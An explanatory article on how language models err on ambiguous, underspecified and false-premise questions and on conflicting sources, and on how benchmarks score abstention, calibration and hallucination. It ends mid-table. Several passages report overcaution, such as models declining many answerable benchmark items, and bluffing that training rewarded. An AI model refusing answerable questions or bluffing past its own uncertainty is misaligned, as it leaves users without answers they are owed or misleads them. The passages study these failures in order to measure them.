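# Where and why language model errors concentrate: ambiguous questions, conflicting sources and decisions to decline

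## What counts as an error when a question may have no single answer

Researchers usually grade a language model's replies against an answer key, marking each one right or wrong. This works for a question like "What is the capital of France?", but it is harder to apply when a question has two reasonable readings, when the sources behind an answer disagree, or when the best reply gives no definite answer. Anyone measuring how often models err in these cases must first decide what counts as an error.

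### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) describes a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. "I don't know" is generated in the same way as any name or date that could be given instead, and it has its own probability.

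A language model usually chooses each token partly by chance, so it can give different answers to the same question. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the first author's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, as the birthday is in autumn.

The probabilities come from training, which runs in stages. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues a text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) outlines the usual sequence. Developers first fine-tune the model to imitate examples of good responses to instructions. Then they collect human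 judgments about which responses are better and train the model to produce the preferred kind. More recently they have added a stage in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers, typically in mathematics and code, and earns a reward for getting them right. Because these problems are chosen to have clear answers, this stage gives the model little practice with questions that don't.

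Training with checkable rewards is also a common way to produce reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before the final answer. In retrieval, a search system fetches documents and adds them to the input alongside the question, without changing the model itself. The model can then draw on both the documents and what it learned in training, and these can conflict.

### Five awkward questions

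"When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is an ambiguous question, one with two or more reasonable readings that have different answers. Films of that name came out in 1967 and 2006. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) pairs this question with a clear version that asks about "the 2006 film" and so contains its own answer. A model that replies "2006" to the ambiguous version has said something true about one of the films, but it has chosen that film without telling the user.

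Suppose someone asks when a bridge opened, and retrieval returns two pages, one giving 1931 and the other 1932. The question has a single reading and presumably a single true answer, but the evidence does not settle it. This is a source conflict, meaning a disagreement among retrieved documents, or between a document and what the model learned in training. Some conflicts can be resolved by preferring the more recent figure. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, compares two replies about the population of Paraguay (OpenAI, 2025). One gives about 6.97 million, from a web search in January 2025. The other gives 6.11 million, from the 2022 census, and OpenAI marks it as a violation because the figure is probably out of date. Recency does not help with the bridge, so the honest reply gives both years and the source of each.

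The third case comes from Kirichenko and colleagues. A dog's owner has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram of body weight and asks how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight. The owner's meaning is clear, but the question is underspecified because it lacks a fact that the answer depends on. A 10 kg dog would get 50 mg and a 30 kg dog 150 mg, so any reply that gives a single dose assumes a weight the owner didn't state. A useful reply can explain the multiplication and ask for the weight.

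Itai and colleagues also ask who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*, which doesn't exist. They took the title from a collection of invented facts. The question contains a false premise, an untrue assumption built into its wording, so any author's name in the reply is a fabrication.

In their last pair, Itai and colleagues contrast a request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock with a request for one on drafting a weekly meal plan. The model may well have learned enough to write a good lock-picking tutorial, but they label the request harmful and expect the model to decline it. Plenty of locksmiths and hobbyists would disagree with the label, which shows that this case depends much more on somebody's policy than on the facts.

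### Three reasons to decline

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on declining to answer, groups the reasons for declining into three categories: the query may be defective, the model may not know the answer, or the request may conflict with human values. The survey treats these as separate checks. The system should decline if any check fails outright and answer if all succeed. For results in between, the designer has to choose a rule for combining the checks.

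The right reply depends on why the model isn't answering. If the question is defective, the model can point out the defect or ask for what is missing, and the user can often fix the question in a few words. If the model lacks the knowledge, it should say "I don't know" or search, and rewording the question will not necessarily help. If a policy forbids a lock-picking tutorial, more facts about the lock will not make the tutorial permissible unless the policy has an exception that covers them.

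Some cases do not fit neatly into one category. Wen and colleagues classify source conflicts as problems with the query, although nothing is wrong with the question about the bridge, and the problem arises only when it is combined with the documents. *Starlight Reverie* could belong to either of two categories. Someone with a complete library catalogue would call the question defective, while Itai and colleagues classify it as missing knowledge. Their choice is reasonable because a model may be unable to distinguish an invented novel from a real but obscure one. "I can't find a novel by that title" is then a safer reply than a flat statement that the book does not exist. Classifications of questions about taste and opinion also differ. The survey places them under human values, while Kirichenko and colleagues group them with missing context and false premises, as questions without a definite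 answer.

Kirichenko and colleagues' benchmark, a collection of 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, excludes refusals based on policy, safety or copyright. It is useful to have separate terms for the two behaviors. Abstention means giving no definite answer because the question or the model's knowledge does not support one. The model may admit ignorance, ask for clarification or point out what makes the question unanswerable. A safety refusal means declining a request because it is harmful or not allowed, whatever the model knows. Wen and colleagues use "abstention" for both, but a score that combines them can credit a model for being cautious about a burglary question when the test was meant to measure whether it noticed that a question left out a body weight needed for the answer.

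### The possible outcomes

When a model can abstain, grading its responses takes more than the categories right and wrong. Wen and colleagues use a grid that compares how a question should be handled with what the model does.

| | Definite answer, matches the key | Definite answer, does not match | No definite answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The model should answer** | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Over-abstention |
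| **The model should abstain** | (no such outcome) | False commitment | Correct abstention |

The four basic outcomes are a correct answer, a wrong answer, a correct abstention and an over-abstention, where the model abstains on a question it should have answered. A false commitment is a wrong answer that a model gives when it should have abstained. *Answering the Wrong Question* (Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) describes such failures as correct-looking replies to a different question from the one the user asked. The dog example fits this description because "150 mg" answers a question about a 30 kg dog.

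Leaving the cell empty is a choice, and it means that "2006" counts against the model in the *Casino Royale* case even though a film of that name came out in 2006. Not every study makes the same choice, and the difference can be large. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five openly available models on 142 factual questions, each in a complete form and a form with the main referent removed. A question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Both forms had the same answer key. When the referent was removed, the models asked for clarification or declined 33.7% of the time, matched the key 31.8% of the time and missed it 34.5% of the time.

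The error rate on the stripped questions depends on what counts as an error and which questions are included. It is 34.5% of all the stripped questions, or 52% of the ones the models answered. Counting requests for clarification as errors too raises the overall rate to about 68%. Counting only definite answers, but treating all of them as false commitments even when they happened to be correct, gives about 66%. That is probably too harsh, because some of the stripped questions still pointed strongly to one answer.

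Raters sometimes wrongly count requests for clarification as failures. In a study by Sadi and colleagues, both raters at first marked many pure requests for clarification as incorrect, against their own written rules. Their agreement looked excellent because they made the same mistake. In the sample that both scored, they gave all 19 such replies the same wrong label. The team relabelled 247 replies before the final analysis and recommends scoring clarification as a separate outcome.

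Someone also has to decide which row of the grid a question belongs to. An annotator can do this for *Casino Royale* by reading the question, but not for a gap in knowledge, because one model may have learned an obscure fact that another never saw. Gourabathina and colleagues base the label on the model's performance, so the model should abstain when its answer would be wrong and answer when it would be right. By that standard, "I don't know" can be a correct abstention on a school arithmetic problem that has a clear answer, although the same reply would be an over-abstention if the label depended only on the question.

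Some replies are hard to classify as either answers or abstentions. "I can't say for certain, but perhaps 2006" is a partial abstention in the survey's terms. Sadi and colleagues would treat it as an answer and check the year. Kirichenko and colleagues might count it as an abstention, because their broad definition includes expressions of uncertainty and caveats.

Not every ambiguous question calls for abstention. In one example from OpenAI's Model Spec, a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, which could be the city in New York or the one in Minnesota. The approved reply assumes New York and mentions the assumption, while stopping to ask is a violation. But when a user asks for the roster of "the Giants", the model should ask which team or cover the possibilities, unless it already has a record of the user's favourite. The stated principle is to weigh the consequences of a wrong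 assumption against the nuisance of a question. In another example, a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. Guessing ibuprofen is a violation, and so is replying "I can't answer that." The approved reply explains that the label is hard to read and asks for the name of the drug. The grid would put this reply and the flat refusal in the same cell.

OpenAI also ranks outcomes more finely, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Over-abstention is therefore a less serious error than a confident mistake, whereas the bare grid does not rank the two. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a later update to the document, dated 18 August 2026, that clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

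### What "hallucination" covers

Public discussion often calls these failures hallucinations, but the meaning of the word has changed over time. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces it to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. In research on summarization, it came to mean any statement that the source did not support, even a true one. As models began to answer questions without a source text, the meaning expanded to include fluent text that is factually wrong.

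Researchers still disagree about what counts as a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods and treat them as a special case of the errors that models make. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue for a stricter definition that includes only confident wrong answers and never "I don't know". They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in their titles and found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that hallucination should be kept separate from expressed uncertainty, but only four reported having done so in their own work.

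Liu and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to call an output a hallucination until someone has specified which reference decides what is true and how to handle sources that disagree. They imagine a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where he lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general questions would call it correct. Their definition also allows a claim to be unknown rather than true or false. Without a rule for choosing between the two pages about the bridge, a confident "1932" would seem to count as unknown, which would make it a false commitment but not a hallucination.

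Bluffing is harder to classify. Liu and colleagues want to exclude cases where a model may register its own uncertainty but answers confidently because training rewarded it for doing so. Yet their formal definition depends only on whether the output contains a false claim, so it still covers a wrong birthday given as a bluff. Kalai and colleagues treat this kind of guess as central to the subject.

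Each definition covers only some of the failures in the five examples. An invented author for *Starlight Reverie* is a hallucination under nearly any definition. The answer "2006" is true of one film. A forbidden lock-picking tutorial could be entirely accurate. A model that declines to name the author of *Pride and Prejudice* has made no false claim, but it leaves the user without the answer.

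## How answers, abstentions and confidence are scored

Take an invented test of 150 questions. The model should answer 100 of them and abstain on the other 50. One imaginary model gets these results, with a letter for each count:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | No definite answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Should answer (100)** | C = 70 | W = 25 | O = 5 (over-abstention) |
| **Should abstain (50)** | (no such outcome) | F = 20 (false commitment) | A = 30 (correct abstention) |

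Most published scores are ratios of these five counts.

| Measure | Formula | On this table |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on answerable questions | C / (C + W + O) | 70/100 = 70% |
| Accuracy with credit for abstentions | (C + A) / all | 100/150 = 67% |
| Abstention precision | A / (A + O) | 30/35 = 86% |
| Abstention recall | A / (A + F) | 30/50 = 60% |
| Over-abstention rate | O / (C + W + O) | 5/100 = 5% |
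| Accuracy among answered questions | C / (C + W + F) | 70/115 = 61% |

Abstention precision is the share of the model's abstentions that were appropriate. Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. On a test with 50 unanswerable questions, a model that abstained once, correctly, and answered everything else would have perfect precision and a recall of 2%.

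Accuracy among answered questions is the chance that a definite answer is right, so it is probably the measure closest to what a user cares about. Here it is nine points below the accuracy on answerable questions, mainly because the model also gave 20 definite answers to questions that had no correct answer.

Some of these figures depend on how many unanswerable questions the test includes. Suppose it has 100 instead of 50, and the model abstains on the same share of them. Abstention precision rises from 86% to 92%, and accuracy among answered questions falls from 61% to 52%. Abstention recall and the over-abstention rate do not change, because each uses only one row of the table. Applying a benchmark's precision to a real product therefore requires knowing how often the product's users ask unanswerable questions.

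### Two definitions of abstention recall

Kirichenko and colleagues use the recall formula above in AbstentionBench. Wen and colleagues describe the measure in much the same words, as the proportion of cases where a model abstains when it should, but their formula, A / (W + F + A), has an extra term in the denominator. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) adopted this version in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* for ArcticAbstain, a benchmark of Arctic science questions. They point out that it differs from recall on unanswerable items alone. On the invented table, Wen and colleagues' formula gives 30/75, or 40%, while AbstentionBench's gives 60%.

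The difference comes from the 25 wrong answers to answerable questions. If the developer taught the model those 25 facts, its recall under the ArcticAbstain formula would rise from 40% to 60% without any more abstentions.

The longer formula can be justified if a model should abstain whenever its answer would be wrong, which is how Gourabathina and colleagues set their labels. The 25 wrong answers are then missed abstentions and belong in the denominator. But by that standard, some of the five over-abstentions may be correct too, because the model might have answered those questions wrongly. ArcticAbstain's precision formula counts all five as mistakes. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, therefore combines two standards for when a model should abstain.

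The choice of formula also changes the score. Calculated from the published rates, recall for Claude Fable 5.1, one of the models in ArcticAbstain, is 47% by AbstentionBench's formula and about 39% by the longer one.

### Scoring a level of confidence

A count of abstentions treats each decision as yes or no. Many studies instead attach a confidence score to each answer. The score may be a percentage that the model states, a probability computed from its tokens, or the share of repeated attempts that agree. Suppose the imaginary model gave one of two confidence levels with each of its 115 definite answers:

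| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| 60% | 55 | 22 | 40% |

Calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its success rate. The usual method is to group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. The model here is overconfident by 10 points in one group and 20 in the other, so its calibration error is (60 × 10 + 55 × 20) / 115, or about 15 points. Wen and colleagues also list a variant for abstention, which compares the probability of abstaining with how often the abstentions were right.

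AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. The 70 correct and 45 wrong answers form 3,150 pairs. The correct answer has 90% confidence and the wrong one has 60% in 1,584 of these pairs, and the two are tied in another 1,302. AUROC is therefore (1,584 + 651) / 3,150, or 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

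A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. If the imaginary model's confidence scores were 80% and 40% instead of 90% and 60%, its calibration error would fall to zero, but its AUROC would still be 0.71 because the order of the answers would not change. If its confidence were 61% for every answer, it would be almost perfectly calibrated on average, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and the scores would be useless for deciding which answers to withhold.

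The risk-coverage curve shows what a user would gain by withholding answers. Coverage is the share of all questions that the model answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. If the imaginary model gave only its 90%-confidence answers, it would cover 60 of the 150 questions, or 40%, with a risk of 20%. Adding the less confident answers raises coverage to 77% and risk to 39%. If the model had to answer every question, at least half its answers would be wrong, since 50 have no correct answer.

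Researchers often reduce the curve to one number. One option is the area under it, which averages the risk over all possible cut-offs, so lower is better. Another is to set a required accuracy and report the share of questions the model can answer while meeting it. For a required accuracy of 80%, that share would be 40% here. This figure is often more practical, because a hospital or a bank is more likely to have a maximum error rate in mind than a target for the area under the curve.

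### Discrimination and the answering threshold

Discrimination is how well a model's confidence or behaviour separates questions it should answer from those it should not. The answering threshold is the minimum confidence at which it answers. In the example above, answering only at 90% and answering at 60% or more are two thresholds applied to the same ranking. A developer can make a model abstain more often by raising the threshold, without improving its discrimination.

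Wilcox and colleagues' design for ArcticAbstain helps separate the two. They started with 84,829 papers from keyword searches, narrowed them to 4,420 candidates and then assessed the full texts. Language models extracted one finding from each eligible paper, wrote a question about it and proposed wrong answers. A separate step kept a wrong answer only if something in the paper contradicted it, since a statement can be true even if the paper doesn't mention it.

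Each of the 194 resulting questions has two forms. In one, the model chooses among the correct answer, three wrong answers and "I abstain from answering." In the other, a fourth wrong answer replaces the correct one, so only abstaining earns credit. Eight models, all set to high reasoning effort, answered both forms three times, giving 9,312 responses.

| Model | Abstained, correct option present | Abstained, correct option removed | Change in points |
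|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | +11.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | +2.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | +6.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | +10.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | +3.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | +2.6 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | +1.9 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | +1.5 |

Abstention ranged from 0.0% to 63.0% when the correct option was present. Removing that option raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average. All the models abstained more often, as they should, but after a correction for running eight tests at once, the increase was statistically significant only for Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra.

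The middle column is abstention recall by AbstentionBench's formula. ChatGPT Astra's recall is high mostly because it has a high threshold for answering. It also abstained on 63% of the questions when the right answer was on the list, so recall alone overstates how well it notices that no option is right.

Combined scores do not necessarily fix this. A program that always chose "I abstain" would score 0.50 on accuracy with credit for abstentions, because half of the items have no correct option. Seven of the eight models scored lower. The program's F1 score would be 0.67, higher than that of the best model, ChatGPT Astra, at 0.62.

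Abstention precision, by contrast, can be high even when a model rarely abstains where it should. ChatGPT 5.6 Terra had 100% precision because it never abstained when the correct option was present, but it abstained on only 1.5% of the questions where it should have.

If the choice to abstain is treated as a score with two levels, the change between the columns can also be converted to an AUROC, which equals one half plus half the change. The average change of 5.05 points gives about 0.525 and ChatGPT Astra's 11.1 points gives about 0.556, both close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

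That is a poor result, but it probably somewhat understates the models' ability to discriminate, because a model that never learned a finding cannot detect that the correct option is missing. The published scores imply that ChatGPT Astra chose the correct option on about 34% of the questions that had one, chose a wrong option on about 3%, and abstained on the rest. Its abstention rate could therefore have risen by at most 37 points, and it rose by 11.

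ChatGPT 5.6 Terra had far more room for change. It chose the correct option about 52% of the time, presumably sometimes by luck, and when that option was removed it nearly always picked another. These results do not show whether it ranks questions badly or answers regardless of the ranking, because a model with perfect discrimination and a threshold of zero would show no change on this test.

Some of the questions may also be flawed. No Arctic scientist reviewed a sample, and Wilcox and colleagues do not know how many errors the automated checks missed. If a supposedly wrong option is true, the score counts a model's correct choice of it in the second form as a false commitment.

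ArcticAbstain used a single prompt, so it does not show how far instructions can move a threshold. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested this on questions that combine text and images. They made some questions unanswerable, for example by hiding or blurring part of a picture or by adding a contradiction. On their benchmark's exam-style questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 1.2% of the unanswerable ones under a standard prompt. A stricter prompt that spelled out consequences for wrong answers raised this to 41.7%, while accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 60.7% to 59.7%.

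Such a large gain with so little loss of accuracy suggests that the model could already tell many of these questions apart, but that its usual threshold kept this ability from showing in its answers. GPT-5's correct abstentions rose less, from 4.9% to 37.2%, and its accuracy fell more, from 68.3% to 61.8%.

Madhusudhan and colleagues also added a second model that could veto the first one's answer. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles and the standard prompt, correct abstention reached 82.9%, but accuracy on answerable questions dropped to 38.2%. No arrangement they tried got above 65% on both measures.

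### AA-Omniscience

Factual recall needs slightly different scores, because every question has an answer but the model may not know it. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual recall for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original version has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, from law and medicine to software. The model has no search tool or documents and is prompted to abstain unless it is confident.

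A grading model sorts each reply into one of four groups: correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. A partially correct reply is accurate but not precise enough, such as "25" where the reference answer is 24.8. The test then reports three scores:

- accuracy = correct / all questions
- net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions
- hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

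The net score runs from −100 to 100. A correct answer raises it, a wrong answer lowers it by the same amount, and an abstention counts as zero. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct, so it is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong. On the top row of the invented table it would be 25/30, or 83%, although the model answered only a quarter of those questions wrongly.

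Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) on both accuracy, at 79%, and net score, at 67. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so the model gets 79 − 67 = 12 of every 100 questions wrong. Of the 21 it doesn't answer correctly, it answers 12 wrongly, which gives an estimated hallucination rate of 57%. Allowing for rounding in the published figures, the rate is still above 51%.

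When the model with the best overall record doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one 57% of the time. This is less alarming for users than it sounds, because only about 13% of its definite answers are wrong.

A small or weak model can have a much lower hallucination rate than a stronger one and still be far less reliable. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lowest hallucination rates, 26%, but an accuracy of only 16%. Out of every 100 questions, it answered 16 correctly and about 22 (26% of the remaining 84) incorrectly. On the current version, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at 4% each, followed by LFM3-1.7B at 8%. LFM3-1.7B's name suggests that it has 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so it seems unlikely that its low rate comes from knowing the answers.

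A high hallucination rate also does not prove that a model is badly calibrated. Under the net score, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. A model that is 60% sure of every answer and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its best policy is to answer everything. Out of 100 questions it gets 60 right and 40 wrong, for a net score of 20 and a hallucination rate of 100%. A user who needs fewer errors would want a higher threshold, but adopting one would lower the model's net score.

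The net score can also stay the same when a model's behaviour changes. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Claude Fable 5.1 with its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, on the older set of questions. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, and the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. By the formulas above, the newer model gave about 1.8 more right answers and about 1.8 more wrong ones per hundred questions, so both models had a net score of roughly 43. Whether the newer model is an improvement depends on how much a wrong answer harms the person who relies on it.

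These scores have risen quickly. At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. A model that declined every question would have come fourth. The current 67 is far higher, even though version 1.1 lowered most models' scores by removing questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis tests the Claude Fable models with Anthropic's default fallback switched on, which passes requests that trigger a safety flag to another Claude model, so a few of the answers may not be Fable's own.

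AA-Omniscience tests very little of how a model handles ambiguous questions or conflicting sources. The software that writes the questions removes or rewrites any that could have more than one answer. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The model receives no documents, so it has no sources to reconcile. The test measures what a model knows and whether it says so when it doesn't know the answer to a clear question. A model could score 100 and still answer "2006" when a user asks when *Casino Royale* came out, without checking which film they meant.

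### Multiple choice and free conversation

A multiple-choice test can include "I abstain from answering" as an option, which makes it clear whether a model abstained. But users in ordinary conversation don't offer that option, so the model has to notice the problem with a question and raise it unprompted.

Wilcox and colleagues acknowledge that their test measures whether a model rejects a bad set of options, which is different from abstaining spontaneously in open-ended scientific work. All 194 of their questions have an answer in the source paper. A model that knew the finding would be right to state it in conversation, but in the second form of the test it has to abstain because the designers removed that answer from the list.

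The format could bias the results toward or against abstention. Listing abstention as an option may encourage it, and Wen and colleagues cite work in which adding "None of the above" to multiple-choice questions helped. But four specific answers may lead a model to choose the most plausible one. The wording could matter too, because "None of these is correct" is a claim about the options, while "I abstain from answering" sounds more like a refusal to take part. Only the second phrase was available, even to a model that had ruled out all four answers.

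For these reasons, the 5.05-point average is good evidence of how these models handle a list with no correct option, but much weaker evidence of how often they would challenge a user's flawed question.

### Can a model judge recognise an abstention?

Free-form replies avoid the problems of multiple choice, but researchers must then decide which replies are abstentions. They usually automate this because there are thousands of replies to label. Madhusudhan and colleagues search each reply for phrases from a long list. This method is inexpensive and repeatable, but it may count a reply like "I don't know the exact day, but the bridge opened in 1932" as an abstention, even though it gives a definite year.

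The more common method is to have a second language model judge the replies. Kirichenko and colleagues tested three candidate judges. They labelled 300 replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B by hand, discussed their disagreements, and used half of the replies to refine the judge and half to test it.

| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 86% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 94% | 75% |
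| GPT-4o | 89% | 96% | 77% |

Here precision and recall measure how well the judge spots abstentions, appropriate or not. The accuracies are nearly identical, and Kirichenko and colleagues chose the smallest model because it was cheap and had the best recall.

However, the three judges make different mistakes, which would affect the abstention rates measured with them. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of replies a judge labels as abstentions for each one that people labelled that way. This ratio is about 0.97 for the small Llama model and 0.80 for the other two. If those ratios held more widely, a model that abstained half of the time would appear to abstain 48% of the time with the small judge and 40% with either of the larger ones. That eight-point difference is bigger than the average effect in ArcticAbstain.

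Using the same judge for every model helps when comparing them, because errors that affect all models equally largely cancel out. The judge's errors won't cancel out if one model says "I don't know" and another mentions its doubts only in the third paragraph. A gap of a few points between models with different styles may therefore come from the judge. Comparing abstention rates across papers that used different judges is even riskier.

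Two features of the instructions to the AbstentionBench judge could also raise the scores. The first is a broad definition of abstention, which includes even replies that point out an ambiguity and then answer the question under every reading, or that correct a false premise and then answer the corrected question. Both are good replies, but they give the user an answer.

The other, more worrying feature is that the judge sees the label recording whether the model should have abstained. When abstaining was correct, the judge may therefore be more likely to count a vague reply as an abstention, which would inflate recall. The judge is told that the label can be noisy, which may weaken this effect, but hiding the label would have been safer.

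Factual answers are easier to judge because they can be compared with a reference answer, but the choice of judge still matters. Jackson and colleagues chose a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade AA-Omniscience because it agreed with human graders better than three other models did. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the graders for its Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests. The same models then scored slightly higher, and their rankings changed little.

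## Whether errors really concentrate in these cases

Suppose a model answers 900 clear questions and 100 ambiguous ones, and gets 5% of the clear ones and 60% of the ambiguous ones wrong. It makes 45 errors on the clear questions and 60 on the ambiguous ones, or 105 in all. The ambiguous questions make up a tenth of the test but account for 57% of the errors.

The 60% is an error rate. It tells a user how risky it is to ask an ambiguous question. The 57% is a share of all errors, and it tells a developer how many of the model's mistakes would disappear if it handled ambiguity perfectly. The share depends on the mix of questions, while the rate does not:

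| Ambiguous questions per 1,000 | Errors on clear questions | Errors on ambiguous questions | Ambiguous share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49 | 12 | 20% |
| 100 | 45 | 60 | 57% |
| 500 | 25 | 300 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 600 | 100% |

Saying that errors concentrate in a category is a fairly weak claim. It means that the category's share of the errors is larger than its share of the questions, which is true whenever its error rate is above the model's average. The claim that most errors fall in a category is stronger, because it also depends on how often people ask such questions. With the rates above, ambiguous questions account for half of all errors once they make up one question in 13. A benchmark made only of hard cases, like the one in the bottom row of the table, can measure the error rate on those cases but not their share of all errors.

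Ambiguous questions' share of errors can also rise without any change in how a model handles ambiguity. If the error rate on the 900 clear questions fell from 5% to 1%, those questions would produce nine errors, and the ambiguous questions' share would rise from 57% to 87%. Some of the concentration in newer models may therefore be due to progress on clear questions.

### Adding defects to questions that models got right

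Comparing ambiguous questions with clear ones can be misleading if the ambiguous ones also cover harder subjects. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by starting with questions that models could answer and then introducing flaws into them.

They took 100 questions, each with a Wikipedia passage containing the answer, and kept only questions that all the leading models in their study had answered correctly. Four language models then altered the question or the passage, following 176 written recipes for six types of defect at three strengths. A model being tested should answer at the lowest strength, where the question is still answerable, and abstain at the two higher strengths. The same four models checked every alteration, and an item was kept only if all four approved it. The final set has 1,600 items.

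In one example, "When did the East India Company take control of India?" becomes "When did the company take control of India?", and the passage gains a sentence about the Dutch East India Company's trading posts. The model is expected to abstain because "the company" could mean the British or the Dutch one. This is debatable, since the Dutch company never took control of India and a well-informed reader could fairly assume the question is about the British one.

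A second set of 1,506 items uses ten passages per question, at most five of them relevant. In both sets, the prompt told models to give either an answer or a code naming the defect. These are the average rates at which models answered when they should have abstained:

| Defect | Answered, one passage | Answered, ten passages |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 50.1% | 32.4% |
| Contradiction | 12.3% | 44.2% |
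| Missing information | 11.5% | 56.9% |
| False premise | 4.3% | 11.9% |
| Wrong level of detail | 5.7% | 52.8% |
| Opinion or prediction requested | 9.5% | 33.3% |

"Wrong level of detail" covers cases like asking for a city's average income when the passage gives only two people's salaries. An opinion question might be which of two paintings is more beautiful when the passage gives only their sizes.

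The leading models had answered all the one-passage questions correctly before the changes, so unfamiliar subject matter can't explain these failures. Chance might explain some of the rise, since a model that got a question right once could miss it on a second try, but it is unlikely to explain a rate of 50%.

With one passage, false commitments were concentrated in ambiguous items. These were 13% of the items that called for abstention but produced about 47% of the false commitments, calculated from the published rates and the number of items of each type. With ten passages, they were 7.5% of the items and produced about 7% of the false commitments, so the concentration disappeared. Contradictions and missing information became much harder for the model to notice, perhaps because it had to compare or search through more text.

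An expert in computational linguistics also checked 180 items from each set and judged 93.1% of the one-passage items and 88.3% of the ten-passage items to be valid. Ambiguous items were judged valid least often in both sets, at 88.3% with one passage and 83.3% with ten. Even if models answered every invalid ambiguous item in the one-passage set, they would still have answered about 43% of the valid ones.

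The models were also too cautious. They abstained on 34% of the one-passage items that were still answerable and 46% of the ten-passage ones. In the one-passage set, that is about 184 over-abstentions per model, compared with 150 false commitments. GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the items it should have declined, but declined more than 60% of those it should have answered. Offering a list of codes for declining probably encouraged this caution, so false commitments may well be more common in ordinary conversation.

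Muhamed and colleagues' headline figures are stricter than the table, because an abstention counts as correct only if the model names the right defect. Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest with one passage, at 73.0%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored highest with ten, at 47.4%. On one-passage items with the wrong level of detail, models named the right defect only 8% of the time, usually reporting missing information instead. But they withheld an answer 94% of the time, which would still have spared the user a made-up figure.

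RefusalBench is good evidence that these defects cause errors, at least in models from 2024 and 2025. Its designers chose how many items of each type to include, so it can't show what share of errors the defects cause in everyday use.

### What went wrong in 1,497 answers about the news

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected errors first and then sorted them by cause. Over 14 days in February 2026, they asked six chatbots with web search 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on that day's BBC reporting in six languages. The chatbots answered 88.1% of the questions correctly on average. Three language models then classified the 1,497 errors by majority vote.

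| Cause | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Found no relevant or sufficient content | 581 | 38.8% |
| Used a related source with different details | 490 | 32.7% |
| Found the information but gave a malformed reply | 137 | 9.2% |
| Overrode the evidence with its own reasoning or beliefs | 123 | 8.2% |
| Attached a fact to the wrong person, place or organization | 67 | 4.5% |
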